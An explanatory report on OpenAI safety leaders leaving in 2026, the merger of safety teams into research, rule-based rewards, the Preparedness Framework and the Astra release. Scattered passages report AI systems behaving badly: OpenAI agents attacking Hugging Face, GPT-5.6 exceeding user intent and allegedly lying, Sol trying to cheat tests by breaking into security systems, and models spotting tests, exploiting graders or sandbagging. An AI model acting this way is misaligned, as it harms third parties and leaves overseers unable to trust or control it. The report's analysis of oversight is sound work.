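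Of the possible explanations, reorganisation fits the timing best. OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team early in the year, and in July it moved its safety teams into the research organisation under Mia Glaese. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a statement quoted by Pearl that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development". The company used very similar language about ethics a few weeks later. Managers who want every research team to handle ethics may see less need for an ethics lead, and the lead may see less of a future in the job.

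OpenAI hired Bakalar into its technical staff, but no public account identifies her team or her manager, so it is unclear whether the July changes affected her. She had been through a similar change at Meta, which broke up its responsible AI team in 2023, according to the summary of the Tencent essay. The summary gives this as her reason for moving to OpenAI, but she did not move until 2025, well over a year later.

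Axios offers a broader version of this explanation, attributing OpenAI's recent personnel changes to strategy. A source told the outlet that Greg Brockman was building a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. This helps explain Dresser's exit, since OpenAI replaced her with Dali Rajic, an executive from the security company Wiz. It explains much less about Bakalar's departure, since she is an ethicist and OpenAI is not publicly known to have replaced her.

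Bakalar may have left for a better offer. She probably had other options, since few candidates have led ethics work at two companies of this size, and the Financial Times noted that AI developers have been hiring more ethicists and philosophers as their systems become more powerful and humanlike. But no company has said it hired her. People who leave for a better job usually mention it within a few months, so this counts mildly against the explanation. It doesn't count for more because she seems slow to announce job changes. Her LinkedIn profile still listed the OpenAI job when the news broke, weeks after she had left.

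Bakalar may have left because she had too little influence. In the IE interview, she said that she believed in ethics as "implementable" and had little use for lists of principles that amount to "grand statements". She would have had good reason to leave if nobody acted on her advice. According to one person, she was the only employee doing ethics work full time, and OpenAI's public description of how it writes its Model Spec includes no role for an ethicist. She stayed for less than a year, after six years at Meta.

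All of this concerns how her job was set up, however, and reveals little about how colleagues treated her. A lone specialist can have a lot of influence if the right people consult them. The Huxiu summary states as fact that she lacked organisational support and a voice, which is a plausible guess about a single ethicist in a fast-moving company. An account from Bakalar or a colleague of advice that OpenAI ignored would support the claim, but none has become public.

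These explanations can overlap. A reorganisation might have reduced her influence, for example, and made an outside offer more attractive. Reorganisation has slightly more evidence than the others because it fits both the dates and OpenAI's own description of how it handles ethics, but it is still an inference from timing. The public evidence does not rule out a dismissal or a purely personal reason.

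### The question of a successor

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a successor, a new post for Bakalar or any later statement by her about leaving. The lack of a named successor is only modest evidence that OpenAI has left the work undone. The company did not announce her exit, which the public learned of from a newspaper weeks later, so it could also have filled the post without an announcement. Or it could have divided her subjects among researchers with other titles, which would fit its statement. OpenAI has still not publicly answered Pearl's question from August about whether it employs an ethicist.

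## Joshua Achiam and the closing of the Mission Alignment team

Joshua Achiam left OpenAI in the same month as Bakalar, but he announced it himself in a public farewell note. He had spent nine years there as a safety researcher, as head of the Mission Alignment team and finally as "chief futurist". OpenAI had closed his team about six months earlier. The team did not do technical alignment research, although some coverage treats its closure as a blow to that work. The closure did leave some subjects without an obvious owner.

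### From safety research to acceptable risk

Achiam studied physics and aerospace engineering because he hoped to see people travel faster than light. He came to think that AI could help solve such problems, as he recalled in a talk for the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts and enthusiasts. OpenAI (2026) posted the talk on 26 February. He earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. He joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and became a full-time employee that December, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California that covered his court testimony.

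He specialised in safe exploration, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and a robot or a car can make some that nobody should allow. Researchers commonly deal with this by keeping two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing harm. They then train the system to

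maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*,

where *d* is a limit they choose in advance. Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel, and the limit is one collision per thousand trips. A good training method will find the fastest way to deliver parcels within that limit. If the researchers tighten it to one collision per ten thousand trips, the same method will probably produce a slower robot. But nothing in the method can tell them which limit is right, because that depends on what pedestrians would put up with in return for quick deliveries.

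Achiam reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. He said in the talk that he had started with the technical side of safety and gradually realised that some of its questions called for "negotiation with society as a whole about what counts as acceptable risk". In his view, people have to tell each other what they feel good and bad about, somebody has to turn their answers into specifications, and engineers have to build those into the technology.

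This resembles the fairness paper that Bakalar co-wrote at Facebook, which also left value judgements to people and measurement to engineers. The difficulty is agreeing on a specification. Achiam spoke of specifications "that everyone agrees on", but Bakalar thought people would never agree exactly, and OpenAI defends its own rulebook for models partly because people disagree about values. Achiam did not explain who should set the limit if the negotiation fails, or whether a company with a finished model should wait for the result.

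### What the team did

Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced her departure the same day, as did two key researchers, according to Platformer.

Much of the later confusion came from the team's name. Alignment usually refers to how a model behaves, but Achiam's team was concerned with whether the technology would serve OpenAI's mission. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model might do exactly what its users ask while nearly all the benefits go to a few rich countries. It is also possible for a company devoted to the public good to build a model that disobeys it.

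An OpenAI spokesperson called the team a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Achiam described a broader role, telling the Forum that as head of the team he had concentrated on how AI might affect international security, how philanthropies could use it to help people, and which new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks. The last subject is safety work in a wide sense, but none of the three involves training or testing a model.

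Other accounts gave the team more responsibility. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* credits it with ensuring that OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the company's mission. If that is right, the team was a kind of internal auditor, and closing it removed a check on the company. But neither OpenAI's description nor Achiam's mentions such a role, and there is no public sign that the team could overrule anybody. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, said the team's purpose concerned the company's AI models. 吕 added to the confusion by translating the team's name into Chinese as 目标对齐, "goal alignment", which sounds like the technical problem of AI alignment.

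Mission Alignment started only four months after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, but it had a handful of people and worked on a different subject. Gizmodo and The Next Web nonetheless treated it as Superalignment's successor.

Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team is a more likely predecessor to Mission Alignment, since Mission Alignment inherited some of that team's projects and the subjects Achiam listed overlap with that team's work.

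### Where the work went

Platformer broke the news of the closing in February 2026 and reported that OpenAI had moved all seven employees to other teams. Data Phoenix put the number at six or seven. It reported that OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation and said the employees were doing similar work elsewhere in the company, but did not say where. The spokesperson quoted by dev.ua said that the whole company now did the team's work.

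Technology companies had been making this argument for years. When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility teams, and that all of them claimed the work was better done throughout the company than by a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety and a say in decisions.

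This is more convincing for some parts of Achiam's work than for others. Managers throughout a company can explain its mission to employees, and it may even be better if they do. Thinking about risks that no existing framework covers is more likely to be dropped, because no other team's procedures require it and a researcher with a product deadline will rarely find time for it.

Other teams at OpenAI carried out alignment research before and after the closing, and the company continued its tests for catastrophic risks. But the closing left whatever remained of Brundage's projects without a team for the second time in about sixteen months. Achiam continued to work on some of his subjects, above all international security, in his next job. OpenAI has not said who, if anyone, continued the work on philanthropy.

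### The chief futurist post

Achiam called the new post "novel and experimental". He wrote in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, a piece for OpenAI's policy newsletter, that his aim was to study "how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". His one named colleague was Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy and the intelligence community.

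He divided the effects of AI into social life, the economy, science and technology, and security. In the Forum talk he said he spent his weeks reading, talking to experts and policymakers, and writing, and hoped to publish something substantial about every two weeks. He also wanted to be open with the public about what could go wrong. On the economy, for instance, he doubted that markets would adapt fast enough by themselves, and favoured new or larger social safety nets.

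His most developed argument was that competition over computing power could lead to a crisis between countries. An AI model often gives a better answer if it runs for longer, which takes more computing power. Achiam compared this to chess, where a program that looks ten moves ahead will almost always beat one that looks five ahead. If the same holds for strategy, a country with far more computing power than its rival could plan better in any contest between them. Each country would then have a reason to match or exceed the other's supply, and one that fell badly behind might feel threatened. He wanted researchers to look for ways to defuse such a crisis, as strategists did for nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s.

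The analogy is limited because chess players see the whole board and the rules never change, while a government planning a blockade has poor information about its opponent, and thinking for longer doesn't supply what is missing. Achiam did say that the subject needed systematic study. He also wrote a paper on AI and international security with Pruet, Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber, all of OpenAI. Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, summarised the paper's main point in the same newsletter, writing that experts disagree so widely about where AI is going that the uncertainty is itself a strategic risk, because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate.

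It is harder to judge whether the post was a demotion. 吕 calls it a nominal position and says Achiam lost the power to review new products before launch. She cites no source for this, and nothing in his own account suggests that he ever had that power. He told the Forum that he liked to take part in the company's discussions of difficult questions, "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest, which sounds like an adviser's role. However, he did go from managing a team of about seven to working with one colleague.

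### His testimony in *Musk v. Altman*

On 13 May 2026, Achiam testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, argued that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose for profit. Achiam was one of several witnesses who disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments, according to Miller (2026) in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*.

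Achiam told the jury about a staff meeting in 2018, when Musk was leaving the board. Musk said that OpenAI was not making enough progress against Google's DeepMind and that he wanted to move faster on his own. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race to develop AGI. Achiam told him that such a race was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was among those who thanked him after the argument, according to *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职* (秦, 2026), a report for the Shanghai outlet The Paper.

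The story is good evidence that OpenAI's staff in 2018 admired people who spoke up about safety, but it is weaker evidence about the company in 2026. The about 50 or 60 people at that meeting were nearly the entire staff. Musk was also leaving, so challenging him carried less risk than challenging an executive who was staying.

Achiam also testified that the present company was deeply committed to safety and irretrievably dedicated to its mission, and that Altman and Brockman worked unbelievably hard. Under cross-examination he agreed that his equity in OpenAI had been worth more than $10 million. He stood to gain from the company's success, though that doesn't make his praise insincere.

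Murati had given the jury a less flattering account a week earlier. In a video deposition, she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Murati now runs a competing company, so she had interests of her own. Still, her evidence concerned a particular decision, and a general statement about the company's commitment does not refute it, since most of the staff could have cared a great deal about safety even if an executive tried to get around a review.

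Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit within days. The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so its verdict was not a finding about how well OpenAI handled safety.

### His exit

Eight weeks after testifying, Achiam announced that 24 July would be his last day. Januschewsky dated the announcement to 1 July, but this is probably a mistake. 吕's report, published at 8.11 a.m. on 8 July in Beijing, treated the announcement as that day's news, which puts it on 7 July in California.

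Achiam wrote in his farewell note that he had no particular reason for leaving, but had been thinking about it for a long time and the moment felt right. He wrote that the world had now glimpsed the secret of what AI could become, so it was possible to work for the mission outside a leading laboratory. He recalled that computers could neither talk nor reason when he arrived, and that he now had a two-year-old son. He ended the note with a dedication to safe AGI and did not name a new employer or project.

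In February Achiam had told the Forum that present systems were already close to what people used to mean by AGI, and that within a couple of years everyone would look back and see that the threshold had been passed. Someone with that view might be expected to stay where the most advanced models are being built, but Achiam evidently thought he could do as much from outside, as Brundage had thought in 2024. Unlike Brundage, he did not complain about restrictions on publishing or about the company's preparations.

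Achiam's departure note was friendly, and the complaint about OpenAI came from the press. 吕 linked his exit in her headline to a widening rift between commerce and safety at the company, and in the article she called it typical of the departures from its "safety faction". Axios listed him in August among the losses from the safety and alignment teams, although he had been working on the wider effects of AI since February. A departing executive with valuable shares has reasons to be polite, so the note does not rule out a disagreement. But he had praised the company under oath two months earlier, and no colleague has publicly contradicted his account.

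Changes to Achiam's job may have mattered more. He had been futurist for less than six months, and OpenAI was already setting up another team in a related area. On 18 June, Dean Ball announced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would join OpenAI on 6 July to lead Strategic Futures, a small new team working on policy for the most advanced AI. He was due to start the day before Achiam's announcement. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one, since Achiam said he had been thinking about leaving for a long time.

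OpenAI had not announced a successor when the Chinese reports appeared, and it has not publicly presented Ball as one, though his subject overlaps with Achiam's. Achiam had planned a series of essays on how AI would change society. In August, Ball's team launched a blog whose overarching question, according to *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), is how a free society should be restructured to protect individual rights and agency. So OpenAI still pays people to think about the long-term effects of AI on society, but in Achiam it lost someone who had also spent years working on technical safety.

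As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Achiam taking a new job. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a long interview about AI's hacking abilities and whether AGI had already arrived, appeared on the website of the investment firm a16z on 4 August, eleven days after his last day at OpenAI. It still introduced him as OpenAI's chief futurist, so he probably recorded it before he left.

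## Johannes Heidecke and the merger of safety with research

Johannes Heidecke ran much more of OpenAI's safety work than Bakalar or Achiam. He joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst. His staff in Safety Systems assessed the risks of each model before release and worked to reduce them, according to IT之家's summary of a Business Insider report. In July 2026 OpenAI put the safety teams under a research executive, and Heidecke left the same month.

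### Turning written rules into a score

Rule-based rewards, one of the methods in Heidecke's remit, help explain why a safety team might want to work closely with the people who train models. Developers improve a language model by having it write many answers, scoring each one, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score, called the reward, often comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people find helpful. If developers used only that score, the model would tend to help with requests it should refuse.

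Rule-based rewards add another score for following the rules. Safety staff first write down how the model should respond to a certain kind of request. If somebody asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, for instance, they might want a short refusal without a lecture. They then break the rule into simple statements that are true or false of any answer, such as "the answer gives usable instructions". Another language model acts as a grader and estimates the probability that each statement is true. Each statement also has a weight, positive for a good feature and negative for a bad one. The total is

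reward = helpfulness score + *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

where *p* is the grader's probability for a statement and *w* is its weight.

Three answers to the lock question might score as follows, using invented figures and a grader that is certain of every judgement (1 for true, 0 for false).

| Answer | Helpfulness | Gives instructions (weight −4) | Declines (weight +2) | Lectures the user (weight −1) | Reward |
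|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

On helpfulness alone, the full instructions would win by 3 to 1. With the rules added, the polite refusal ranks first, so training pushes the model towards it. When the policy changes, staff can rewrite a statement or change a weight instead of collecting thousands of new human ratings.

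The weights are a value judgement, much like the cost ratio in Bakalar's fairness paper. If the staff had chosen −0.5 for giving instructions and +0.5 for declining, the response with instructions would again have scored higher, by 2.5 to 1.5. The method also covers only behaviour that somebody thought of and could describe, and a model may learn to satisfy the grader without following the rule. OpenAI was still working on this kind of problem in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed the exploitation of weak rewards and graders among the behaviours the company was trying to reduce.

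Safety staff can use this method only while a model is still in training. If they don't see the model until it is finished, they can put filters around it, ask for more training or advise a delay, but by then any of these may hold up a launch. This is a good technical reason to involve them early, though it doesn't settle who should manage them.

### The new reporting line

Zeff (2026) gives the main account of the reorganisation in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, which Wired published on 10 July. He had seen a memo to staff from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen wrote that Mia Glaese, until then vice-president of research and head of alignment, would take on a larger role covering research and safety, and that the safety teams would now report to her. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at the company, would report to Glaese as interim head of Safety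 Systems.

| | Before the change | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |
| That person's manager | Not public | Mia Glaese |
| Glaese's title | Vice-president of research, head of alignment | Vice-president of research and safety |
| Glaese's manager | Not public | Mark Chen, according to one commentary |

The commentary, a Substack newsletter post titled *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, gives no source for this, but it is probably right, since Chen runs research and announced the change.

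The table doesn't show who Heidecke reported to before July, so it is hard to know how large the change was. If he already reported to Chen, safety was already under the head of research, and the merger added one manager between the safety teams and Chen. If he reported to Sam Altman or another executive outside research, the safety teams lost a reporting line to the top of the company that didn't go through research. Much of the criticism assumes something like the second case.

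Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, had been vice-president of research and safety, so OpenAI had combined the two in a senior post before. The Next Web nevertheless described Glaese's title as newly created.

In July The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor to Heidecke. On 18 August a company spokesperson, disputing a report about the Preparedness team, referred to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The word "interim" had disappeared from her title within six weeks, but there is no public record that OpenAI made the appointment permanent, and the spokesperson may have shortened the title.

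The changes continued after the July memo. In mid-August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

### Heidecke's exit

News reports differ on whether Heidecke resigned before or after the merger. Zeff wrote that the resignation followed the merger. The summary under The Next Web's headline put the resignation first, but the article's first sentence put the merger first. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI said Heidecke decided to leave while the company was bringing safety closer to the rest of research.

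These accounts are compatible if the merger took some time. OpenAI had begun to integrate the teams, on a date it has not published, before Heidecke told staff in the week of 6 July that he was leaving. Chen presumably knew this when he wrote the memo, because he named a stand-in for Heidecke in it.

Heidecke's last day is less certain. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* says it was at the end of July, and Januschewsky's German post gives 24 July, but neither cites a source. Since 24 July was also Achiam's last day, Januschewsky may have mixed up the two men. Fortune (2026) wrote as if Heidecke had left by 11 August.

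Fortune wrote that Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the attack on 21 July, eleven days after the news that he was leaving. But if he left in late July, he still worked there at the time of the confirmation. He might have known about the incident when he gave notice, though no public account says so.

No source reports that the merger made him leave. OpenAI linked the two only by their timing. Jackson Chen's (2026) Engadget headline, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, suggests a closer connection than Zeff reported.

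Heidecke's departure could still be connected to the merger. OpenAI gave the enlarged job to Glaese, and the head of Safety Systems would report to her. Many managers would start looking for another job after that, whatever they thought of the new structure. Heidecke had also been at the company for about five years, which is a long time in this industry. He had made no public statement by 14 July, and there is no public record of him explaining his decision since.

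Heidecke has given no reason for leaving, but commentators have attributed a motive to him. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* groups him with Jan Leike and Achiam and says that all the departing leaders cited versions of the same complaint, that OpenAI's structure did not match its mission. That is roughly true of Leike, but not of Achiam or Heidecke. The analyst Andrew Curran was less specific, and compared the rapid turnover of OpenAI's safety leaders to a curse in the *Harry Potter* books.

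### Chen's reason for the merger

Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that the time between releases had shrunk greatly. "As a result," he wrote, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before."

Suppose a full set of safety tests takes three weeks. A company that releases a model every six months can finish the model, give it to the testers and wait for the results. If it releases a model every month, the tests take up most of the time between releases, and researchers are training the next model before the results arrive. The testers then have to start on unfinished versions, and they need researchers to tell them what is coming and which late changes might make the early results out of date. A manager in charge of both groups can make sure that researchers and testers coordinate in this way.

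An OpenAI spokesperson made the more general argument to Business Insider that people need to understand a model's basic capabilities to make good decisions about safety, and need to understand the possible consequences for safety to make good decisions about research.

But a company that struggles to coordinate its safety work at its current pace could also slow down, which is the main complaint in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Chen named the pace of training as the source of the difficulty but proposed changing the organisation rather than the pace. The quoted parts of the memo don't explain why. The likely reason is competition, which Bakalar also blamed.

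The commentary's example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the week Heidecke gave notice. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended when working on software. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at the company, publicly drew attention to the finding. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that Carroll had done so, and thought the model also had a lying problem.

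The critics have a point, since OpenAI released the model despite finding a worrying tendency. But the company disclosed the finding, added safeguards and released the model in stages over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved. The commentary goes too far in calling the merger OpenAI's response to the finding. OpenAI was already integrating the teams when Heidecke decided to leave, and neither Chen nor the company gave the finding as a reason.

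### Early influence or independence

Chen told Wired that the merger would give safety work an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* predicts that safety staff will instead be further from the decisions that set the pace of releases.

The case for Chen's view is largely about timing. A researcher can easily change the training data or the reward in the second week of a project. The same change is much harder after the company has spent months on training and told customers to expect a launch, and by then everyone involved has a reason to find the model acceptable. A separate safety team that comes in at this stage may lose the argument even if it is independent. Safety staff who share meetings and data with the researchers are likely to hear about a problem sooner and understand it better.

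Glaese's background also supports this case. She was head of alignment before the merger, so OpenAI chose somebody who had been working on how models behave. She also doesn't run the commercial side. Zeff reported that Greg Brockman was in charge of products and was taking over the strategy for selling them, so Glaese is not the person who promises a sales team a model by a certain date.

Glaese is responsible for research, though, and OpenAI presumably judges a research executive partly by how soon good models appear. If Jain's staff wanted another two weeks to test a model and the researchers wanted to move on, separate safety and research managers could take the disagreement to someone above them both, who would have to hear each side. After the merger, Glaese can settle it herself. She may well choose correctly, but even if she acts in good faith, her superiors might never learn that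 there was a disagreement. Critics quoted in general terms by The Next Web call this a loss of structural independence, which leaves a safety team with less power to delay or block a product.

OpenAI's defenders could answer that other people still have that power. There is no public sign that the merger weakened the board's Safety and Security Committee. But its members are directors with other work who depend largely on what OpenAI's staff tell them. If managers settle a dispute several levels below the board, the directors may receive a single recommendation and have no reason to question it. The Safety Advisory Group could have the same problem because it reviews evidence that other people produce.

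A company can also protect safety work by deciding in advance who has the burden of proof. OpenAI adopted such a rule for training and testing after the Hugging Face incident. Software monitors its models and alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people who want to continue have to make the case, so reporting lines matter less. They still matter somewhat, because the teams themselves decide what counts as conclusive.

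Launches are harder to govern in this way. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reasonable people can disagree about what is sufficient.

### The decision to release Astra

Astra was the first model after the merger whose release OpenAI publicly delayed over safety. On 7 August the company determined that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the model's release and parts of its development. This may have been the first time a leading AI developer committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*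 (2026).

By then OpenAI had also decided to slow some training because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

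The test results mostly supported the decision. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models. Another test gave each model extremely difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

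However, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on Astra that the model's "monitorability" had fallen compared with Sol's. This means, roughly, that it is harder to tell from the model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. The company also noted that its tests were less informative because models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than usual. Since Astra looked safer than its predecessor but was harder to check, careful reviewers could have disagreed about whether to approve the release or ask for another month.

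Supporters of the merger can point out that the safety work reached far into the model's development. OpenAI held back training runs and applied its alignment methods at more stages, which would be difficult for a team that only inspects finished models. Critics can reply that the company made these changes just after its own agents had broken into another business, and that it had told the US government about the delay. Under that much pressure, OpenAI would probably have slowed down even without the merger. *Path to Astra* does not name the people who made the decision or mention whether anybody opposed it.

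Astra's delay therefore shows that safety concerns can still hold back a model under the new structure, but it is weak evidence that the structure helped. Internal dates would be a better test of Chen's account, which would look right if safety staff began testing Astra at an earlier stage than they had with GPT-5.6 and warned of its hacking ability before training was far advanced.

To judge the critics' account, an outsider would need to know whether any of Jain's staff asked for more time than OpenAI took, who refused them, and whether the board's committee heard about it. The critics' main fear would have come true if Glaese turned down such a request and the directors approved the release without knowing. If the request reached the directors and they rejected it, the reporting line would have worked, even if the decision was wrong.

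A less dramatic launch than Astra would be a better test of the merger, because OpenAI has the strongest reason to overrule its safety staff when there has been no recent incident and a competitor is about to release a similar model. A long delay under those conditions would be good evidence that the merger is working. If there were no delays, the result would be harder to interpret, because the safety staff might have fixed every problem early, as Chen hoped, or might have stopped asking for delays.

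## Sandhini Agarwal's exit and the dispute over the Preparedness team

Sandhini Agarwal also left OpenAI in July 2026. Axios mentioned her exit in one sentence of an August article on the company's departing executives and said she had previously led AI safety teams there. Little else about her departure is public, and neither she nor OpenAI has given a reason for it.

Obsolete reported that she chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, but she may no longer have been chair when she left. Members serve one-year terms and the chair is supposed to rotate, so the term she began in about February 2025 would have ended in early 2026 unless OpenAI's leadership reappointed her.

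### How the Preparedness Framework works

The group works under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023 and replaced with a second version in April 2025. There is no public record of a third. In a separate document issued in May 2026 on its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

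OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that deepens one user's depression. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm and testers can measure it. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to undo.

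Three kinds of capability meet these conditions, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
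| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Do research as a superhuman scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and now deals with it through the Model Spec and its usage rules. It also keeps a separate list of capabilities it is still learning to measure, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

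A model at the High level needs security controls against theft while OpenAI is developing it. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

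If OpenAI were preparing to release a model that was unusually good at biology, staff would run automated tests on a version that almost never refuses requests, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. They would send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group could then decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, or ask for slower, more thorough work, such as laboratory studies by outside experts.

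If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways somebody could use it to cause severe harm, the protection against each, and how well that protection works. The group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough and makes a recommendation. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

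The group has little formal power. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and can act without waiting for its advice. Its influence therefore depends heavily on who its members are and whether executives listen to them.

The policy also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that one company's safeguards achieve little when people can get the same dangerous capabilities from another. But the least careful developer can then lead the others to lower their standards. OpenAI tries to limit this by requiring that any change be public, that it not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

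*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique from April 2025, found it very unclear how much assurance about the misuse safeguards would be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

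### The heads of the Preparedness team

Three people are known to have led the team that did much of this testing, and none of them held the job for a full year.

| Head | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | Until July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | He stepped down and joined a healthcare team |
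| Dylan Scandinaro | February to about July 2026 | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

All three gave up the post but stayed at the company, whereas Agarwal and Heidecke left. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's removal. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the removal was alarming because Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but it would help explain why outsiders paid so much attention to the team's later changes.

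Candela's move looks more like a personal choice. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern", eleven years after he last contributed code, because management had taken him away from practical work. OpenAI said he had been closely involved in preparing the new Framework, which it published the day after his announcement.

It is unclear who, if anyone, led the team for most of the following year. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with different teams focusing on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had therefore already spread this work across teams once before it went back to a single head in February 2026, when it hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness.

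Scandinaro now works on the implications of recursively self-improving AI, according to The Next Web. This is one of the Framework's three categories, so his responsibilities have narrowed, though the subject may well be the hardest of the three. In the 2025 policy, OpenAI gave the example of a generational advance, like the one from o1 to o3, taking only four weeks. If models improved at that speed, reviewers might still be assessing one generation when the next was ready.

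### What the two accounts dispute

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. It said the company had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas including biological and cyber risk. The Next Web published an article based on this report without first asking OpenAI for comment, and later admitted it should have.

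On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's reply to its article.

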